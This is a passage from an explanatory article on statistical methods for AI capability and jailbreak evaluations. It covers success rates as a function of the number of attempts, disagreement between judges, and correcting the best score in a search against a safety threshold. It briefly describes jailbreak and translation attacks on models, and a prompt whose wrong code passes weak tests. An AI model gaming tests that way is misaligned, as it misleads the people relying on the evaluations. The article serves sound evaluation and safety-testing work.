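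The change in the number of responses may not fully explain the reversal. Rewriting also went from five separate searches to one, so it had fewer starting points. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal without changing how either method worked. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was ahead after a single attempt, but another had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Within 1,000 attempts, the second method succeeded on 93% of requests and the first on 75%. A claim that one method is stronger than another therefore needs to include the number of attempts.

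The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues' strictest judge, a language model with written criteria, gave the 50% success rate reported earlier for 100 responses to each plain request. For the same experiment, a trained classifier gave 80%, and a judge that only checked for refusal phrases gave 100%. For attacks that translated requests into less common languages, the refusal-phrase judge counted 96.0% as successes and the language model counted 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 responses chosen for scoring had only translated the request back into English. Success rates from judges that differ this much are not comparable, even for the same number of attempts.

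### What to publish

Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing success rates across a range of attempts instead of at a single number. For model B, the developer could publish:

| Attempts | Tasks solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 7% to 17% |
| 5 | 23% | 16% to 30% |
| 10 | 30% | 22% to 38% |
| 20 | 40% | 30% to 50% |

A graph could show every number of attempts from 1 to 20. The intervals here come from how much the estimates vary between tasks at each number of attempts, the method used in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026). Another option is to resample the tasks many times, keeping all the attempts at each task together, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does. Treating all 2,000 attempts as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

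The intervals also show that model A's 7-point lead is uncertain. Its 30% success rate has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and model B's 23% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the developers used different samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference is nearly 6 points, so chance could easily explain the lead.

The developer should also publish the number of attempts and successes for each task. Readers can then calculate the chance of at least one success in any number of attempts up to 20, and combine the results with those from other reports. They can also calculate the chance that every attempt succeeds, which matters more to someone who needs a reliable model. For a task that model B solved in 10 of 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 98.4%, but the chance of five successes is 1.6%.

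If identifying the tasks would help attackers, the developer can publish just the number of tasks with no successes, the number with one, and so on. Model B's five-row table didn't describe any tasks, but it was enough to calculate the whole curve.

Singh and Singh advise evaluators to keep forecasts separate from measurements. A graph for model B could show measurements as a solid line up to 20 attempts and forecasts as a dashed line beyond that. A note could name the statistical model used for the forecast, and a shaded area could show the range of results consistent with the data. Where possible, the evaluator should also test the forecast by running many more attempts on a few of the tasks.

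## Discounting the best score and confirming it on fresh runs

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if its model can solve 40% of a certain kind of programming task. An evaluator tries 40 configurations on the same 60 tasks, with one program per task from each, and publishes these invented results:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Configurations | 40, all planned in advance |
| Tasks | 60 |
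| Average score | 31% |
| Standard deviation of the 40 scores | 6 points |
| Best score | 45% (27 tasks) |
| Threshold | 40% (24 tasks) |

The best score is 5 points above the threshold. That would be weak evidence even without a search, because a configuration with a true success rate of exactly 40% would solve 27 or more of 60 tasks about a quarter of the time. The search weakens the evidence further.

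### Luck in the best of 40 scores

Start by assuming that all 40 configurations are equally good, with a true success rate of 31%. The standard deviation of one score is then:

√(0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 60) = 6.0 points

The highest of several independent draws from a bell curve lies above the centre by an amount that depends only on the number of draws. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give averages of 1.03 standard deviations for four draws and 1.77 for 16. For 40 draws it is 2.16, so:

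average luck in the best score = 2.16 × 6.0 = 13 points

The best of 40 equally good configurations would therefore score about 44% on average. The common shortcut √(2 ln N) gives 2.72 instead of 2.16 for 40 draws, which would overstate the gain from luck by about 3 points.

The 40 scores are unlikely to be independent, since every configuration faced the same tasks. Suppose that each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.6. We can then split the chance variation in each score into a shared part, with 60% of the variance, and a part of its own, with 40%. An easy set of tasks raises all 40 scores together, so it doesn't help any configuration to win. Only the configuration's own part matters, and its standard deviation is 6.0 × √0.4, or 3.8 points:

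average luck in the best score = 2.16 × 3.8 = 8 points

The luck also varies from one search to the next:

| If all configurations are equally good | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the best over the mean | 13 points | 8 points |
| Standard deviation of that lead | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Chance of a lead of 14 points or more | Nearly half | About 1% |

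Luck could easily produce a 14-point lead if the scores are independent, but would rarely do so if their correlation is 0.6. In that case, some configurations are probably better than average.

Even then, the report doesn't show that any configuration exceeds 40%. Subtracting the average luck from 45% leaves 32% in the first case and 37% in the second. The scores also share part of their variation. With a correlation of 0.6, this shared part has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so all 40 scores could easily be several points too high or too low together. Trying more configurations on the same 60 tasks would not reduce this error.

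A reader may conclude that the evaluator has not shown whether the model is above or below the threshold.

These calculations assume one attempt per task, roughly bell-shaped scores, the same correlation between every pair of configurations, and a list of configurations that the evaluator did not revise after seeing results. They also assume that all configurations are equally good, which makes the luck in the top score as large as possible, and real differences between configurations reduce it. Xu and colleagues estimated this luck on 14 public benchmarks. The largest estimate was 3.9 points, on a benchmark with 81 models and only 50 tasks.

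### False passes by the judge

Errors by the judge are a separate problem. Suppose the developer also claims that the model can solve one especially hard task, because one of 200 attempts at it passed the hidden tests. If the tests pass 0.5% of wrong programs and their mistakes are independent, a model that can't solve the task would still get at least one pass with probability:

1 − 0.995^200 = 63%

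If the judge's mistakes cluster so much that the 200 attempts are equivalent to 20 independent ones, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%.

Reading the program that passed is often better than either calculation. A corrected p-value of 63% would lead a reader to dismiss the result even if the program were correct, but a programmer can usually tell whether it is correct by reading it. There is also little to read, because with a false-pass rate of 0.5%, 200 incorrect attempts produce one false pass on average. If the programmer catches 95% of false passes, the chance that at least one survives 200 independent attempts falls from 63% to about 5%.

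A false-pass rate of 0.5% would account for only about 0.3 points of the 45% score, since about 69% of a typical configuration's programs are wrong. But the judge may pass wrong programs much more often under some configurations than others. For example, a prompt that encourages the model to write code for the visible examples might get many wrong programs past weak tests. If the judge passed a fifth of that prompt's wrong programs, a true success rate of 31% would become a score of about 45%, and choosing the highest score would favour that prompt.

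The evaluator should therefore read the winner's 27 passing programs, along with some from an average configuration, preferably without knowing which is which. If false passes explain the lead, about eight of the 27 will be wrong. If all 27 are correct, the judge's errors did not cause the lead, but it may still come from a lucky selection of tasks.

When the judge is a language model, the evaluator also needs to correct the scores themselves. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* simulated comparisons between groups of equal quality, using judges with various biases. Standard tests at the 5% level found a difference 15% to 17% of the time. When real judges were used, with a different judge for each group, the same tests found a difference 57% to 97% of the time.

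High agreement between the judge and human raters did not prevent this. With ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common scales, a range researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

The remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the responses, measure how far the judge's scores differ from theirs, and use the difference to correct the comparison. This brought false positives back to about 5%. The paper recommends at least 30 human grades, and its software doesn't report statistics with fewer than 15. If people grade only the suspicious cases instead of a random sample, some of the corrected tests become unreliable.

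### Testing the maximum

Once the evaluator has dealt with the judge, there are three main ways to handle luck in the best score:

| Remedy | Extra model runs | Result for the invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Test the maximum against chance | None | No evidence that any configuration exceeds 40% |
| Shrink the best score towards the mean | None | An estimate of 31% to 39%, depending on the correlation |
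| Test the winner once on 200 new tasks | 200 | Above the threshold if it solves 92 or more |

A maximum-statistic test compares the best score with the best scores that chance would produce in the same search. If the log records every pass and failure, the evaluator can extend the earlier label-swapping test from two models to all 40 configurations:

1. For each task, shuffle the 40 passes and failures among the 40 configurations.
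2. Recalculate all 40 scores and record the highest.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Count the rounds in which the highest score is at least 45%, add one, and divide by 10,001.

The result is a global p-value for the hypothesis that the configurations are interchangeable. Each task keeps its number of passes, so hard tasks stay hard and the evaluator doesn't need to estimate the correlation they cause. The calculation takes seconds on an ordinary computer. The test is usually too cautious if some prompts are near-copies, because shuffling breaks up their similarity and makes the search look wider than it was.

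Shuffling can show that some configurations are better than others, but not that any of them exceeds 40%. To test whether one does, the evaluator can use a bootstrap. Each round imitates a new set of tasks by drawing 60 from the original 60 with replacement. All 40 results for a task stay together, which preserves the correlation between configurations. In each round, the evaluator records the largest rise in any configuration's score above its original value. The evaluator then subtracts from the best score the rise that only 5% of rounds exceed.

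In the invented report, that margin would be about 18 points if the scores are independent, so we could say with 95% confidence only that the winner's true success rate is above 27%. If the scores have a correlation of 0.6, the margin would be about 16 points and the lower bound would be 29%.

The bootstrap can be unreliable with so few tasks. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* simulated comparisons of three to 20 configurations. For pass-or-fail tasks, the intervals from a maximum-based bootstrap should all have been correct at once 95% of the time. They were all correct 78% of the time with 15 tasks, 93% with 50 and 95% with 100. In the worst scenario, they were all correct only 3% of the time. The paper recommends the simpler Šidák correction for intervals with fewer than 100 tasks.

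The same simulations measured the error rates and power of corrections for p-values. Power here means how often a method found the best configuration to be significantly different from every other one. The figures are averages for pass-or-fail tasks, over tests with 15 to 1,000 tasks:

| Method | Chance of any false alarm | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
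| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% |

Shaffer's method relaxes the Bonferroni correction because some combinations of equal and unequal configurations are logically impossible. Romano-Wolf and Westfall-Young resample the data to account for correlation. All three add less than two percentage points of power over Bonferroni, so an evaluator who wants to detect more real differences will usually gain more from adding tasks than from using a better correction.

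The paper recommends Romano-Wolf for tests with at least 30 tasks. It recommends Shaffer's method for smaller tests, and whenever any configuration has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures. Tests of dangerous capabilities often have fewer than five successes, so evaluators will often need Shaffer's method.

### Shrinking the best score

A test gives a p-value or a margin, but readers may want a best estimate of how well the winning configuration really performs. Shrinkage pulls the winner's score towards the average, by an amount that depends on how much of the spread between scores is real:

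reliability = variance of true differences ÷ variance of observed scores

adjusted score = average + reliability × (best score − average)

In the invented report, the 40 scores have a variance of 6², or 36. If their correlation is 0.6, chance accounts for 3.8², or about 14, which leaves 22 for true differences. The reliability is 22 ÷ 36, or 0.60, so the adjusted score is 31 + 0.60 × 14, or about 39%. If the scores are independent, chance accounts for all 36, so the reliability is about zero and the adjusted score is 31%.

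The choice between 31% and 39% depends entirely on the correlation, which the evaluator has to estimate from the results for individual tasks. A reader who has only the average and best scores can't estimate it.

Hu and Tang tested shrinkage on language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers also scored the versions on 600 separate questions to see how good they really were. When the system chose between versions using 16 questions, the winner's true advantage over the average version was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. The measured advantages were too high by 5.0 points on average, and shrinkage reduced that error to 0.6 points.

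A single adjustment is much less accurate than the average. With 16 questions, Hu and Tang's single-run estimates of reliability had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21. In the invented report, changing the reliability by 0.2 would move the adjusted score by almost 3 points.

Shrinkage also can't remove an error that all the scores share, so the estimate would still be too high if the 60 tasks were unusually easy. It makes the estimate too low when one configuration is very different from the rest. Suppose 39 prompts omit the required file format and the 40th includes it. The 40th may really be 14 points better, but the formula would discount part of that lead as luck because the other 39 scores are so similar. An evaluator who sees a plausible reason for a large lead should test whether the lead is real instead of relying on the shrunken estimate.

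Xu and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate the luck directly. With 60 tasks, their method would work as follows:

1. Draw 39 tasks at random with replacement, keeping all 40 results for each task together.
2. Find the configuration with the highest score on those 39 tasks.
3. Subtract that configuration's score on the full 60 tasks from its score on the 39.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
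5. Multiply the average by √(39 ÷ 60), or 0.81, because scores on 60 tasks vary less than scores on 39.

The result is the number of points to subtract from the best score. The method draws fewer than 60 tasks because an ordinary bootstrap treats the small gaps in the original ranking as real. Smaller samples are noisier, so configurations of similar ability swap ranks more often.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations where they knew the true scores, it cut the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error in a single score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. They warn that the method can overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the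 noise.

### One test on new tasks

The most direct remedy is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and test it on another, so the second score needs no correction for the 40 configurations.

How much this matters depends on how stable the winner is. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 prompts to three small open models. They ranked the prompts on five random subsets of a school maths test and five of a general knowledge test, with 50, 100 or 200 questions per subset. Averaged across models, tests and subset sizes, two subsets had the same top prompt only about 19% of the time. Even with 200 questions, five subsets produced between three and five different winners.

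The full rankings were often much more stable. For one model, the rankings of maths prompts from different subsets of 200 questions had an average correlation of 0.91, but the top prompt was the same in only two of ten comparisons. Du and colleagues attribute this to prompts with similar average scores. Clearly bad prompts stayed near the bottom, while the top prompt varied among several good ones. An evaluator can therefore use a small test to discard weak prompts, but shouldn't conclude much from which of the strong ones came first.

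For the invented report, a fresh test would have these steps:

1. Write down the winning configuration, the judge, the threshold and the number of new tasks.
2. Obtain 200 tasks of the same kind that nobody used during the search.
3. Run the winning configuration once on each.
4. Report the result, whatever it is, next to the original 45%.

If the true success rate is 40%, the score on 200 tasks has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With a 5% limit on each kind of error, the evaluator can draw these conclusions:

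| Successes on 200 new tasks | Conclusion about this configuration |
|---|---|
| 92 or more (46%) | Above the threshold |
| 69 to 91 | Not settled |
| 68 or fewer (34%) | Below the threshold |

Suppose the winner solves 76 of the new tasks, a success rate of 38% with a 95% interval from about 32% to 45%. The original 45% was probably too high, but the evaluator still can't tell whether the configuration's true success rate is above or below 40%. The evaluator should report both scores and state that this is unresolved.

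A fresh test removes the bias from selection, but the result still varies by chance. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions were enough to remove the average bias from a reported improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. With 200 tasks, a configuration whose true rate is 50% would reach 92 successes about 89% of the time, while one whose true rate is 45% would do so only about 42% of the time. Raising that 42% to 80% would take about 600 tasks.

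Another 200 runs add only about 8% to the 2,400 in the original search. Writing 200 good tasks may cost far more than running the model on them, especially in fields such as virology, where few people can write or check them. The new tasks must also match the old ones in difficulty. If they are harder, the score may drop for that reason and not because the original score was lucky.

Evaluators can also spoil a fresh test by reusing it. If the winner fails and the evaluator tries the runner-up on the same 200 tasks, those tasks become part of the search. Hu and Tang measured this effect in a system that used the same questions to choose between versions over many rounds. With 16 questions, its final score on them was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on separate questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

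Deciding in advance to test the top three is better. With a Bonferroni correction for three tests, each configuration would need 96 successes instead of 92. The plan requires 400 more runs, but it makes the evaluator less likely to leave out the best configuration because it was slightly unlucky in the search.

An evaluator who can't get new tasks could use 30 of the original 60 to choose the winner and the other 30 to test it. But each score would then have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the evaluator would choose less reliably and measure the winner less precisely. The result would also depend on how the tasks were split.

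Zhang and colleagues reduce this dependence by repeating the split ten times. Each time, they use one half of the tasks to weight every candidate, giving higher scores more weight, and the other half to calculate a weighted average score. On maths questions with candidates from a random search, the ordinary best score was on average 3.1 points above their reference value, and their method's score was almost equal to the reference value. However, they calculated the reference value with the same weighting rule, which favours their method.

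Their main experiments also weight the candidates almost equally. A candidate that scores 45% gets only about 15% more weight than one that scores 31%, so the result is close to the shortlist's average. That would be a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve with the best prompt.

### When the discount hides a real capability

All these corrections reduce false alarms, but they can also lead an evaluator to miss a real capability. Suppose one of the 40 configurations has a true success rate of 50%, well above the 40% threshold. With a Bonferroni correction, it would have to solve 37 of the original 60 tasks (62%) to show that it exceeds the threshold, which would happen only about 5% of the time. A maximum-statistic test that allowed for a correlation of 0.6 would lower the requirement to about 35 tasks and raise the chance to about 12%.

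Now suppose the evaluator applies no correction during the search and tests the winner on 200 new tasks. If the other 39 configurations have a true rate of 31% and the scores are independent, the good one will score highest in the search about 80% of the time. When it does, it will pass the fresh test about 89% of the time, so the evaluator would detect it about 70% of the time overall, with the same 5% limit on false alarms. Most of the difference comes from the 200 extra tasks and from testing only one configuration on them.

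Grosso and colleagues found a loss of power in wider searches as well as in their six-channel example. They simulated a search through 50 groups of events, ten of which contained a real signal. With the Bonferroni correction, they detected only 3.4 of the ten on average. With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, they detected 4.9, but flagged at least one empty group in 22% of simulations, compared with 4% for Bonferroni.

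How lenient an evaluator should be before the fresh test depends on the cost of each mistake. If a developer must decide now whether to add safeguards, it should add them when:

chance that the model is above the threshold > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should act when the chance is above 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to 9%, and if it is 100 times as bad, to 1%.

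In the invented report, a correlation of 0.6 led to an adjusted score of about 39%. The uncertainty, which includes luck in the winner's own score and the shared error, is about 5.5 points, so the winning configuration has roughly a 45% chance of being above the threshold. A developer who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should add the safeguards while the evaluator runs the fresh test. If the scores are independent and the estimated spread between configurations is right, the chance is close to zero, and the developer could reasonably wait.

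The developer should not use the uncertainty to justify a stronger public claim in either direction. Until the fresh test is complete, it can say that the best of 40 configurations scored 45% on 60 tasks, that this score is probably higher than the configuration's true success rate, and that it has added safeguards as a precaution.
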